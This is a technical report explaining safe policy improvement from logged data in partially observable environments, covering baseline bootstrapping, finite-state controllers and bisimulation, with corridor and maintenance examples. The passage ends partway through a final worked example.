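# Safe policy improvement in partially observable environments

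## Improving a policy from logged data when the state is hidden

Safe policy improvement is the reinforcement learning problem of computing a new policy from records of how an existing one behaved. With high probability, the new policy must perform no worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as a maintenance schedule or a robot's control program. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns such rules from the rewards that follow its actions, usually by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the program has only a fixed set of logged data and cannot interact with the environment that produced it. The policy that generated the data is the baseline policy, which many papers call the behavior policy.

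Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, name robotics and healthcare as fields where learning by trial and error on the real system is undesirable or dangerous. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, point to crop management and clinical tests, where a decision's outcome may take years to show. A bad policy could stay in use until then. Someone who already has a working policy will therefore care more about how likely a replacement is to make things worse than about how good it is on average.

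Predictive maintenance is a typical case. A machine's parts wear out, and its operator can keep it running, service it, replace parts or inspect it. Dismantling the machine would show its full condition, but that takes time and stops production. Cassandra, in *A Survey of POMDP Applications*, notes that the cheapest inspections are usually the least thorough, and that a machine may make a faulty product even when its parts are in order. Suppose a firm has logs of inspections and repairs made on a fixed schedule, and now acquires a new machine of the same kind. It wants to use the logs to compute a better schedule, with some assurance that the new schedule will not cost more than the old one. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (Simão, Suilen and Jansen, 2023) gives this as an application of its method.

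The case is hard because the operator cannot see the machine's condition. Most methods for safe policy improvement assume that the learner sees the full state. Simão and colleagues drop that assumption for baselines with memory, but they take the guarantee and the algorithm from the fully observed case.

### The guarantee in a fully observed environment

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model M = ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩, where S is a finite set of states and A is a finite set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking a in s. The discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, gives later rewards less weight. MDPs have the Markov property, which means that the probabilities of the next state and the expected reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

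A policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions, π(a | s). Its performance is the expected discounted sum of rewards from the start,

ρ(π, M) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r₀ is the reward at the first step. Discounting keeps the sum finite. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give it a second reading: the same number is the expected total reward if the process stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. The symbol V_max stands for a known upper limit on the absolute value of the performance. If no single reward exceeds R_max in size, R_max/(1 − γ) will always do.

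Write π_β for the baseline, π_I for the new policy and M∗ for the true environment, whose transition probabilities the learner does not know. The guarantee is then

Pr( ρ(π_I, M∗) ≥ ρ(π_β, M∗) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ζ is the admissible loss, the margin by which the new policy may fall below the baseline, and δ is the tolerated probability of a larger shortfall. This probability is over the logged data, since running the baseline again would produce different logs and therefore a different policy. With δ = 0.05, on average at most one set of logs in twenty leads to a policy that falls below the baseline by more than ζ.

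"Safe" has a narrow meaning here. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) point out in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that ζ is slack, so the new policy need not be an improvement, and that the comparison assumes an acceptable baseline. If the old maintenance schedule lets boilers burst, a new schedule can satisfy the guarantee and still let them burst.

### A model made of counts

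The obvious way to use the logs is to build a model from them. Let #(s, a) be the number of times that action a occurs in state s in the dataset, and #(s, a, s′) the number of times that s′ came next. The estimated transition probability is the observed frequency,

T̃(s′ | s, a) = #(s, a, s′) / #(s, a),

and the estimated reward is the average of the rewards on record for that pair. If an operator serviced a worn machine 40 times and found it in good condition afterwards 30 times, the estimate is 0.75. The resulting model M̃ is the maximum-likelihood MDP. Standard methods find its best policy. One of them, policy iteration, computes the value of each action under the current policy, moves the policy toward the actions with the highest values, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes.

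With little data, the best policy for M̃ can be a very bad policy for M∗. If an action occurs only once in the logs, the model gives its recorded outcome probability 1, so a reckless action that went well that one time always goes well in the model. Optimization makes this worse because it selects the actions with the highest estimates, and actions that went well by luck are over-represented among them.

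Laroche and colleagues measured the effect in a 25-cell grid. An agent must cross from one corner to the opposite one, where it receives a reward of 1. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75, in the opposite direction with probability 0.05 and to either side with probability 0.1 each. The baseline has a performance of 0.4, and the best possible policy reaches 0.6. They generated 100,000 random datasets and computed a policy from each. Plain optimization of M̃ beat the baseline on average, but it fairly often produced catastrophic policies. This happened at times even with very large datasets, because the baseline takes some actions so rarely that a few state-action pairs appear only once or twice.

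Enough data on every pair would remove the danger. The sufficient number that Laroche and colleagues derive from earlier work is

#(s, a) ≥ 8 V_max² / (ζ² (1 − γ)²) · ln( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ )

for all states and actions. The requirement is severe. In the grid there are 25 states and 4 actions, the discount factor is 0.95 and V_max is 1. Take δ = 0.05 and ζ = 0.1, which is half the distance between the baseline and the optimum. The formula then asks for about 8.2 million samples of each of the 100 state-action pairs. It also grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, as Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, observe, because of the term 2^|S| inside the logarithm. And no log of a sensible baseline will contain millions of examples of the actions that the baseline avoids.

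### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB, is the algorithm that Laroche and colleagues propose instead. It gives up on learning about rare actions and leaves them as they are. The user sets a count threshold N∧. Every state-action pair with #(s, a) ≤ N∧ goes into a set U of uncertain pairs, and for these the new policy must copy the baseline:

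π_I(a | s) = π_β(a | s) for every (s, a) in U.

In each state, the probability that remains goes to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated value in M̃. Policy iteration then proceeds as before, within this constraint. Laroche and colleagues illustrate one such step with four actions in a single state:

| Action | Estimated value | Baseline probability | Enough samples? | New probability |
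|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 0.1 | no | 0.1 |
| a₂ | 2 | 0.4 | yes | 0 |
| a₃ | 3 | 0.3 | yes | 0.7 |
| a₄ | 4 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 |

Action a₄ looks best, but the estimate rests on too few samples, so its probability stays at 0.2. Action a₁ looks worst and keeps its probability for the same reason. Only the 0.7 that the baseline gave to a₂ and a₃ can be reassigned, and all of it goes to a₃. Laroche and colleagues also tried a looser rule, under which a rare action may lose probability but not gain any. This rule would reduce a₁ to zero and give a₃ 0.8. In most of their experiments it did better than the strict rule, even on safety, but their proof of the guarantee does not cover it.

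The threshold N∧ sets how cautious the algorithm is. At N∧ = 0, the algorithm simply optimizes the policy on M̃, and at a very high threshold it returns the baseline. In between, the loss ζ that the guarantee allows shrinks as N∧ grows, according to a formula derived from bounds on the error of estimated frequencies. In principle, one could fix ζ first and calculate the threshold from it. Engelen and colleagues report that in practice researchers choose N∧ by hand, because the theoretically required sample sizes are too large, and then compute the resulting ζ. Simão and colleagues, for example, tried thresholds between 5 and 100.

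On the grid, the average over the worst 1% of runs stayed at or above the baseline, except with low thresholds on datasets of only ten trajectories, where it fell slightly below. Results were more mixed on randomly generated MDPs with 50 states. When the baseline was poor, plain optimization did better than SPIBB on small datasets and was also safe, because a poor baseline is easy to beat. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the SPIBB algorithms remained reliable in the worst runs, so the rule is most useful when the current policy is already good.

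The proof also requires that the baseline generated the data. Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid experiment with logs from a uniformly random policy, and SPIBB still did significantly better than its competitors. But it was no longer completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and datasets of at most 20 trajectories.

### Hidden states, histories and beliefs

Everything so far depends on counting how often an action occurs in a state, which an operator cannot do without seeing the machine's state. The standard model for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds to the MDP a finite set Z of observations and a function O(z | s′, a) that gives the probability of observing z after action a has led to state s′. For the machine, S contains the possible conditions of its parts, and Z contains what the operator can notice, such as inspection results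 and the quality of the output. An MDP is the special case in which the observation is the state itself.

A history h is the sequence of observations and actions up to the current step. In a POMDP, a policy may depend on the whole history, so π now assigns a distribution over actions to each history, π(a | h). Performance has the same definition and symbol as before, except that the average is also over the unknown starting state.

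The belief b(s | h) is the probability that the hidden state is s, given the history h. Anyone who knows the model can update it step by step with Bayes' rule. After action a and observation z,

b(s′ | haz) = O(z | s′, a) · Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s | h) / Pr(z | h, a).

Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a row of four squares in which the third is the goal and the other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into the end of the row stays where it is. The agent is equally likely to start on squares 1, 2 and 4. If it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief becomes 0.1 for square 1 and 0.45 each for squares 2 and 4. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of square 4 rises to 0.736. The sequence of moves and observations partly distinguishes the three squares, even though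 no single observation does.

The belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to the future, so a policy that uses the belief can do as well as one that uses the whole history. However, an offline learner cannot compute the belief, because the update requires T and O and the learner has only a log of observations, actions and rewards.

### How much a policy may need to remember

A memoryless policy chooses its action from the latest observation alone, so it behaves the same way in all states that look the same. Choosing at random helps somewhat, because the agent then sometimes takes the right action in each of them, but to act well it generally has to remember earlier observations.

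It can be hard to tell from a problem how much the agent has to remember. In the tiger problem, a standard test case, an agent stands before two doors with a tiger behind one of them. It can open a door or, for a small penalty, listen for the tiger, which gives an unreliable hint. When the hint is right 85% of the time, the best policy that Kaelbling and colleagues compute is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, so the agent only needs to keep a small tally. At 65% reliability, the required lead rises to five and the agent needs a larger tally. The problem still has the same number of states, actions and observations, so its size alone doesn't give a general limit on the memory needed.

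For some POMDPs, no finite amount of memory is enough. As the history grows, the belief can keep taking new values, and the best action may depend on distinctions among them that no fixed number of memory states preserves. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (Meuleau, Kim and colleagues, 2013) gives this as one reason why POMDPs are so hard to solve, since the optimal policy may be infinitely large. Computing an optimal policy is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can do it for every POMDP. With discounted rewards, however, an algorithm can approximate the optimal value to any desired accuracy. Rewards after a sufficiently distant step hardly affect the total, so the algorithm can cut the process off there and solve a finite problem. *Finite-Memory Strategies in POMDPs with Long-Run Average Objectives* (2019) cites this reduction.

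Practical methods therefore restrict themselves to policies with finite memory. Simão and colleagues represent these as finite-state controllers. A finite-state controller ⟨𝒩, n⁰, ψ, η⟩ has a finite set 𝒩 of memory nodes and starts in the node n⁰. At step t, in node n_t and with observation z_t, it does two things:

- It draws an action a_t at random from the distribution ψ(· | n_t, z_t).
- It moves to the next node, n_{t+1} = η(n_t, z_t, a_t).

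A schedule with an inspection every fourth week is a controller with four nodes, used only to count weeks. A controller can also store the last few observations, but the number of nodes it needs grows exponentially with the number of observations stored. Meuleau and colleagues stress that a finite controller can remember events from arbitrarily long ago, but only a limited number of them. As the number of nodes grows, the best controller comes arbitrarily close to the optimal policy.

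### A cue and a corridor

A small POMDP illustrates these definitions. At the start of each run, the agent sees a cue that points left or right with equal probability and doesn't appear again. The agent then enters a corridor where every stretch looks blank. From each blank stretch, a step forward leads to a junction with probability 1/2 and to another blank stretch otherwise. At the junction the agent turns left or right, and the run ends. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it turns the way the cue pointed, and all other rewards are 0.

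A state consists of the agent's position (at the sign, in the corridor or at the junction) and the cued side, which stays fixed throughout the run. This gives six states, plus a final one after the run ends. Before the run ends, there are four possible observations: a left sign, a right sign, a blank stretch and the junction. The junction looks the same whichever side has the reward. The only action before the junction is to go forward. One possible history up to the turn is left sign, forward, blank, forward, blank, forward, junction.

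## Why the baseline's memory must be part of the model

Suppose a baseline policy has been running in this corridor and its operator wants to use the logs to improve it. The corridor is a version of the T-maze, a classic memory test. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025), Tao, Guo and colleagues credit the test to a 2001 paper by Bakker. The baseline and the calculations below are illustrations original to this report.

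The baseline remembers the cue. At the junction it turns to the cued side with probability 0.9 and to the other side with probability 0.1, so its value is 0.9. This ignores discounting, which would multiply every value in the example by the same factor because no policy can change how long the agent takes to reach the junction.

### Treating observations as states

A learner that treats each observation as a state will count how often each turn at the junction led to a reward. In 1,000 runs, the expected counts are:

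| Cue | Turn | Runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 450 | 1 |
| left | right | 50 | 0 |
| right | left | 50 | 0 |
| right | right | 450 | 1 |

The agent turned left in 500 runs and received the reward in 450 of them, so the estimated reward for turning left is 0.9. The estimate for turning right is also 0.9. According to this model, the agent earns 0.9 on average whichever way it turns.

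Every policy that observes only the junction earns 0.5. If it turns left with probability p, it is correct with probability p after a left cue and 1 − p after a right cue, which average 1/2. Left turns did well in the logs because the baseline mostly turned left when the cue was left, but the new policy turns left regardless of the cue.

Baseline bootstrapping does not prevent this. Both turns have about 500 samples, so with any ordinary count threshold the algorithm can move all the probability to whichever turn has the slightly higher estimate. A very high threshold would force it to copy the baseline instead. But a model whose states are observations captures only the baseline's average behavior at the junction, so the copy would turn left half the time and right half the time, and would also earn 0.5.

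More data only make the false guarantee tighter. The formula for a sufficient sample size in a fully observed environment gives about 3.2 million samples of each observation-action pair for five observations (counting one for the end of the run), three actions, γ = 0.95, V_max = 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With a log of that size, the guarantee would be that the new policy loses at most 0.1, with 95% confidence. The true loss is 0.4, or 0.34 after discounting, regardless of the log's length.

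Comparing the model's prediction with the logs would not reveal the problem, because the model predicts 0.9 for the copied baseline, which is exactly the average reward in the logs. The model can even predict an improvement. Suppose the baseline always follows a left cue but follows a right cue only 80% of the time, so that its value is still 0.9. In the logs, left turns then average a reward of 500/600, or 0.83, and right turns average 1.0, because the baseline never turns right after a left cue. The best policy in the model is therefore to always turn right, with a predicted gain of 0.1, but its true value is still 0.4 below the baseline's.

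### Where the estimates go wrong

As the log grows, the counted reward for an observation z and an action a approaches an average over hidden states,

R̃(z, a) → Σ_s Pr(s | z, a) R(s, a),

where Pr(s | z, a) is the share of logged cases with observation z and action a in which the hidden state was s. For a left turn at the junction, the cued side was left in 90% of cases. For a policy that sees only the junction, the relevant probability is 50%. The two differ because the baseline's action depends on the cue, so the action itself is evidence about the hidden state. If the baseline followed the cue with probability q, both turns would appear to pay q. Only a baseline that ignored the cue would give the correct estimate of 0.5.

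Even without this effect, estimates over observations depend on who collected the data. Q-learning estimates the values of actions directly from experience. Sinha and Mahajan (2024) prove in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* that, when the logger acts on the same limited memory as the learner, these estimates converge to values built on an average of the kind above. The limit depends on the logging policy because that policy affects how often each hidden state lies behind an observation. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) demonstrates this dependence for a variant of Q-learning on a problem with four hidden states and two observations.

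Transition probabilities estimated from counts over observations have the same weakness. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) pointed out in *Reinforcement Learning* that a policy computed from these counts will change the transition probabilities once it is in use.

A logger without memory causes a milder error. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) describes a T-maze with a reward of 4 for the correct turn and −0.1 for the wrong one, and a policy that always turns north. After the sign for north, the policy's true return is 4. A calculation that steps from one observation to the next gives 1.95, because it merges the two corridors. This value is wrong for each starting sign but is the correct average over both. In the cue example, the logger's memory also makes the estimate of the new policy's overall value wrong.

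### Adding the memory node to the state

The baseline is a finite-state controller with three memory nodes. It starts in n⁰, moves to n_L after a left sign or to n_R after a right sign, and stays there until the run ends. At the junction, it turns left with probability 0.9 in n_L and 0.1 in n_R.

Now let each state of the model be a pair ⟨n, z⟩ of memory node and observation. The junction becomes two states. In 1,000 runs, ⟨n_L, junction⟩ has about 450 left turns, all rewarded, and about 50 right turns, none rewarded. The estimates for left and right are 1 and 0, which is correct. The improved policy always turns to the cued side and earns 1.0.

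The estimates are now right because the model includes the node and the observation, which are all the baseline uses to choose its action. Given both, the action gives no further evidence about the hidden state. A valid model must also predict what comes next as well as the full history would. A node and an observation are not always enough for this, but they are here because each pair that can occur before the run ends corresponds to exactly one hidden state.

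Copying the baseline now also works. With a count threshold of 20 and only 200 runs, each wrong turn has about 10 samples, so the algorithm leaves its probability at 0.1 and the policy stays at 0.9. With 1,000 runs there are about 50 samples, enough for the algorithm to drop the wrong turns. However, the logs must now cover every pair of node and observation. Zhang and Jiang (2024) call this problem the curse of memory in *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions*.

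Similar errors can arise in maintenance. Suppose a schedule replaces a part every fourth week, and the machine's output looks normal in all four weeks. Every logged case of letting the machine run comes from the first three weeks, when the part is fairly new. If the model's state is only the observation, running looks safe and replacement looks like a waste of money, so the model's best policy may be never to replace the part. If the state also includes the week, the log has no case of letting the machine run in week four, so the algorithm keeps the replacement.

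### What a copy of the baseline needs

The safety of baseline bootstrapping depends on its fallback, which is to copy the baseline. To copy "left with probability 0.9 in n_L", the new policy must track whether it is in n_L at the junction, so it has to update the baseline's memory from the start of each run. Simão and colleagues build this into their problem statement by requiring the new controller to keep the baseline's nodes, initial node and update rule η, so that only the action rule ψ may change. The new policy can also have more memory than the baseline, as long as that memory still determines the baseline's node.

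Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) work out in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* how much memory an exact copy of a policy needs when the policy's behavior depends only on the observable history. Two histories may share a memory state if the policy acts the same way after both, now and after every continuation that can follow both. Continuations that can follow only one of them do not count, because the new observations then distinguish the two histories. In one of their examples, a robot sees which side to grasp an object from and which slot to place it in, and then waits. If each cue has two possible values, the robot must remember two bits while it waits, one bit after the grasp and none after the placement. It behaves the same way during the wait in all four cases, so its actions then do not show what it has to remember. The baseline in the corridor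 likewise needs one bit until it turns, although it only goes forward before that.

In a fully observed environment, a safe improvement method can do without the baseline's memory. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that every policy with memory in an MDP with discounting has a memoryless counterpart with the same expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair. Its action probabilities are the ratios of these visits,

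π̃(a | s) = μ(s, a) / μ(s),

where μ(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the original policy takes a in s, and μ(s) is the sum over actions. Consider a process with a single state, and a policy that continues three times and then stops. Without discounting, its counterpart continues with probability 3/4 at every step. Individual runs differ in length, but on average both policies continue three times and stop once. Performance depends only on these averages, so the two policies perform equally well, and the SPIBB guarantees carry over to baselines with memory.

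The theorem also holds for the hidden states of a POMDP, but it is no use to a policy that cannot observe them. In the corridor, the memoryless counterpart would turn to the cued side with probability 0.9, but it would have to observe the cued side at the junction to do so. Using observations in the ratios instead gives the copy that turns each way half the time. A guarantee relative to that copy could be true but worthless to the operator, since it would ensure only 0.5 − ζ when the present policy already achieves 0.9.

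Knowing the hidden state is not always enough to reproduce the baseline's behavior, either. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, describes an agent that moves along one of two identical-looking lanes and can pass through gates that put it in a particular lane. The logger goes straight ahead with probability 2/3 if it has not yet used a gate, and with probability 1/6 if it has. An agent in a given lane at a given step can have either history, so the lane alone does not determine the logger's probability of going straight.

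### Recovering the nodes from the logs

Simão and colleagues assume that the dataset lists the memory node at every step, next to the observation, action and reward. Ordinary logs may not contain it. If the update rule is deterministic and known, the learner can reconstruct it by replaying each run from the initial node:

n₁ = η(n⁰, z₀, a₀), n₂ = η(n₁, z₁, a₁), and so on.

Sinha and Mahajan unroll their agents' memory in the same way, which makes the memory state a function of the history. This works even though the baseline chooses its actions at random, because the log contains those actions.

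Replaying the rule requires a log that starts at the beginning of the run. If the log starts halfway down the corridor, it doesn't show whether the baseline was in n_L or n_R. Jajoo's logger has only three memory states, but no fixed number of recent steps is always enough to identify the current one, because the agent may have gone straight ahead ever since its last gate.

The learner must also know the rule the baseline uses to update its memory, because learning a suitable memory from the logs is unreliable over long delays. Li and colleagues trained compact policies to imitate an expert on a standard memory test. When the policies had to carry two or three bits for 100 steps, none of 32 training runs produced a sufficient memory.

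If the controller updates its memory at random, observations and actions no longer determine the node. Suppose a different baseline records the wrong side in one run out of ten, and at the junction departs from its note one time in ten. After a left sign, it turns right with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Such a turn is equally likely to come from following a wrong note or departing from a correct one, and the log doesn't show which happened.

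Shelton (2013), in *Policy Improvement for POMDPs using Normalized Importance Sampling*, shows that the probability of the logged actions can still be computed in such cases by summing over all possible sequences of memory states, as the calculation above does for a single note. That probability is enough for methods that reweight whole runs by their probability under a new policy. But a model that counts cases by node needs the actual nodes, so the system must record them, or the random draws that produced them, while it runs.

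Drawing substitute nodes afterwards from the same update rule would reintroduce the original error. With the true notes, a left turn in n_L has an expected reward of 0.9, because the note is right nine times out of ten. With substitutes, the expected reward appears to be 0.98, because the baseline's turn depended on its real note and so still gives evidence about the cue. With correct records, the algorithm could raise this baseline's expected reward from 0.82 to 0.9 by always following the note. It could not do better without changing the update rule, since the remaining errors are in the memory itself.

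Replaying or recording the memory helps only if the log also contains everything else the baseline used. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, 2019) gives an example in which a physician prescribes a drug mainly to wealthier patients, who do better anyway, and the data do not include wealth. Simão and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming the baseline depends only on the observed history.

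## Turning a hidden-state problem into a finite, fully observed one

In the corridor, adding the baseline's memory node to the observation fixed the model because each pair of node and observation corresponded to one hidden state. Simão and colleagues give a general argument for working with such pairs. They rewrite the POMDP as an MDP over histories, then merge histories that have the same future, and finally replace the merged histories with pairs of memory node and observation. They state the assumption needed for the merging, but not the further condition needed for the replacement.

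### Histories as states

An agent always knows its own history, so a decision process whose states are histories is fully observed. This is the history MDP. From history h, action a and observation z lead to the longer history haz, with probability

T_H(haz | h, a) = Σ_s b(s | h) Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) O(z | s′, a),

and the expected reward is

R_H(h, a) = Σ_s b(s | h) R(s, a).

Both formulas average over the belief. In the earlier row of four squares, squares 2 and 4 each have probability 0.45 after one unsuccessful move east. A second move east reaches the goal with probability 0.9 from square 2 and with probability 0.1 from square 4, when the move goes the wrong way. The history in which the agent now sees the goal therefore has probability 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.45.

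Neither formula refers to the baseline. If a policy chooses its actions based only on the history, its action probabilities cancel out of Bayes' rule, so the belief after a given history doesn't depend on which policy produced that history. Every policy for the POMDP is also a memoryless policy for the history MDP and performs equally well in both.

But histories grow at every step, so there are infinitely many of them. With five possible observations and three possible actions, there are already 253,125 sequences of five observations and the four actions between them. The number of times each history appears in the data also becomes very small, because an agent never visits the same history twice in one run. In 1,000 runs of the corridor, only about 16 reach the junction after a left sign and exactly five blank stretches, and the baseline turns right in one or two of those. Each further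 blank stretch halves the number of runs, even though the corridor's length doesn't affect which way the agent should turn.

### Merging histories with the same future

Bisimulation is a notion from the theory of concurrent processes that makes "the same future" precise. Take any division of the histories into classes. It is a bisimulation if any two histories h₁ and h₂ in the same class satisfy two conditions for every action a:

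- R_H(h₁, a) = R_H(h₂, a).
- For every class C, Σ_{h′ ∈ C} T_H(h′ | h₁, a) = Σ_{h′ ∈ C} T_H(h′ | h₂, a).

Two histories are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same class. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) gives this definition for the states of an ordinary MDP and credits it to Givan, Dean and Greig. The sum over each class is needed because two different histories never share a successor. For example, after a left sign, histories with one and two blank stretches have different successors, but these fall into the same classes with the same probabilities.

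For a finite MDP with known probabilities, an algorithm can find the classes by repeated splitting. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, used this approach to build a smallest reduced model that can be used to solve the original. For the corridor, we can do the splitting by hand, starting with all histories in one class and dividing them by expected reward. Histories that end at the junction after a left sign form one class and those after a right sign another, since a left turn earns a reward of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. All other histories stay together for now.

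The next step splits any class whose members have different probabilities of reaching the classes found so far. This separates the blank-stretch histories by whether the sign was left or right, because the two groups lead to different junction classes. Another round separates the left sign, the right sign and the finished run, after which nothing changes. This leaves seven classes: sign, blank stretch and junction for each side, plus the finished run. All histories that reach the junction after a left sign now share one set of counts, with about 500 visits in 1,000 runs.

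Simão and colleagues state the second condition without a sum, requiring T_H(h₁′ | h₁, a) = T_H(h₂′ | h₂, a) for every two bisimilar histories h₁′ and h₂′. Read literally, this contradicts their assumption that every long history is bisimilar to a short one. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are both the same long history g, and h₁′ is a history that can follow g. The short history bisimilar to h₁′ cannot follow g, because it is shorter than g's successors, so its probability is 0 while that of h₁′ is positive. Simão and colleagues cite Givan, Dean and Greig for the definition, so they presumably mean the standard form.

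### The assumption and the finite model

Assumption 1 in their paper is that, for some number k, every history with more than k observations is bisimilar to one with at most k. Only finitely many histories have at most k observations, so there are finitely many classes of bisimilar histories.

The corridor satisfies the assumption with k = 4. The shortest history of a finished run has four observations: the sign, one blank stretch, the junction and the end. Any longer history only adds blank stretches or time after the end, so it belongs to one of the seven classes already found.

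The classes become the states of a new MDP, called the quotient. Write [h] for the class of h. The reward for action a in [h] is R_H(h, a), and the probability of moving to class C is

T_H(C | [h], a) = Σ_{z : haz ∈ C} T_H(haz | h, a).

Every member of [h] gives the same values, so any of them can be used. An optimal policy for the quotient is also optimal for the POMDP, provided the agent can keep track of its current class.

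Simão and colleagues write these formulas with a belief b(s | [h]) attached to the class. Suilen (2025), in *Robust and Reliable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, adds that b(s | [h]) = b(s | h), which is not true in general. For example, a machine might have two hidden faults that give the same rewards and behave the same from then on, and a warning light that showed once which fault occurred. The two resulting histories are bisimilar but have different beliefs. The quotient is still valid, because rewards and class probabilities are averages over the belief, so any mixture of the beliefs within a class gives the same values.

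The assumption requires more than the existence of an optimal finite-memory policy, which is how Simão and colleagues introduce it. The tiger problem with 85% reliable hints has such a policy but, as they note, violates the assumption for every k. Opening the correct door gives a reward of 10 and opening the tiger's door gives −100. If the more promising door leads by one hint, meaning that one more hint points to it than to the other door, the expected reward for opening it is −6.5. The expected reward is 6.7 with a lead of two, 9.4 with three and 9.9 with four. It keeps rising toward 10 as the lead grows, so histories with different leads are never bisimilar and the number of classes is infinite.

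Bisimilarity also requires exact equality. Ferns and colleagues describe two states that have almost identical values but are not bisimilar, because they differ slightly in their chance of reaching a third state, which pays a tiny reward. We cannot confirm exact equality from logs, since estimated frequencies differ by chance even when the true probabilities are equal. Suilen calls the bisimilarity assumption "a strong limitation" and conjectures that a bound on the distance between histories could replace it in the guarantee.

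### From classes to a controller

Simão and colleagues turn the quotient into a controller by numbering the classes and using each one as a memory node. The current class, the action and the next observation must then determine the next class, but standard bisimilarity does not ensure that they do.

Suppose the corridor begins with two signals instead of one. First a lamp is white or yellow, then an arrow points left or right, with equal probability in each case. The reward is on the side the arrow points to if the lamp was white, and on the other side if it was yellow. After seeing only the lamp, the agent has the same prospects whatever the color: the next step leads to the class "reward on the left" or the class "reward on the right", each with probability 1/2. The two histories are therefore bisimilar, and the quotient merges them. But a controller with only one node for the merged class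 doesn't store the color, so it can't use the arrow to determine where the reward is.

Castro, Panangaden and Precup, in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish two notions of bisimulation for beliefs that differ on this point. Both require equal rewards and equal probabilities for each observation. Beyond that, the weak notion compares only the total probability of reaching each class, so the two lamp histories satisfy it. The strong notion requires the two updated beliefs to be strongly bisimilar again after every action and observation. Castro and colleagues prove that two beliefs are strongly bisimilar exactly when they give every sequence of rewards and observations the same probability under every sequence of actions.

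Under strong bisimilarity, each class has a single successor for each action and observation that can occur, so a controller can use the classes as memory nodes. This use requires Assumption 1 to hold in the stronger sense. The corridor with a single sign satisfies this stronger assumption, and its seven classes stay the same.

### Whether the baseline's memory is the right memory

A controller built from the classes has the right memory by construction, but the method does not use that controller. It keeps the nodes 𝒩 and the update rule η of the baseline. The states of the finite-history model are pairs ⟨n, z⟩ of the baseline's node and the current observation, with

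R_H(⟨n, z⟩, a) = Σ_s b(s | ⟨n, z⟩) R(s, a)

and, for n′ = η(n, z, a),

T_H(⟨n′, z′⟩ | ⟨n, z⟩, a) = Σ_s b(s | ⟨n, z⟩) Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) O(z′ | s′, a).

Transitions to any other node have probability 0. (Simão and colleagues put the next observation z′ into η here, although their definition of a controller uses the current one. The version above follows the definition.)

Assumption 1 implies that a suitable finite memory exists, but it does not connect that memory to the baseline's or imply that the last k observations are enough. In the corridor, a window of two observations never contains the sign by the time the agent reaches the junction, so a policy that uses it earns 0.5. A window of four, which matches k, contains the sign only if there were at most two blank stretches, which happens in three quarters of the runs. In the rest, the agent has to guess. Ignoring discounting as before, the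 best such policy earns 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, less than the baseline's 0.9.

Simão and colleagues give the size of such a controller as (|Z| + 1)^k, so the four-observation window needs 1,296 nodes when there are five possible observations. The baseline uses three nodes to store the sign, and a policy with that memory can earn 1.0. Suilen describes the method as one for "k-Markovian" POMDPs, a term that normally means the most recent k steps are sufficient. The corridor does not have this property for any k.

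The missing condition is that any two histories that lead to the same node and observation must be strongly bisimilar. The corridor baseline meets it. Its memory gives eight node-observation pairs for seven classes because it still distinguishes n_L from n_R after the run has ended, but this extra distinction is harmless.

### What goes wrong without the condition

The belief attached to a pair is a mixture of the beliefs after all the histories that lead to it,

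b(s | ⟨n, z⟩) = Σ_h w(h) b(s | h),

where w(h) is the share of visits to the pair that arrive through history h. The individual beliefs b(s | h) do not depend on the policy, but the shares do, since a policy that acts differently produces different histories. If all histories in a pair are strongly bisimilar, the shares have no effect on the rewards or on the probabilities of the next observation. Otherwise, the model describes the environment only as it looks under the baseline.

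Suppose a machine is either fresh or worn but always looks the same. Running it gives a reward of 1 if it is fresh and 0 if it is worn, and leaves it worn. Servicing it gives no reward and makes it fresh. The machine starts fresh, so its condition depends only on the last action. Assumption 1 holds with k = 2. A baseline with a single memory node runs or services the machine at random with equal probability.

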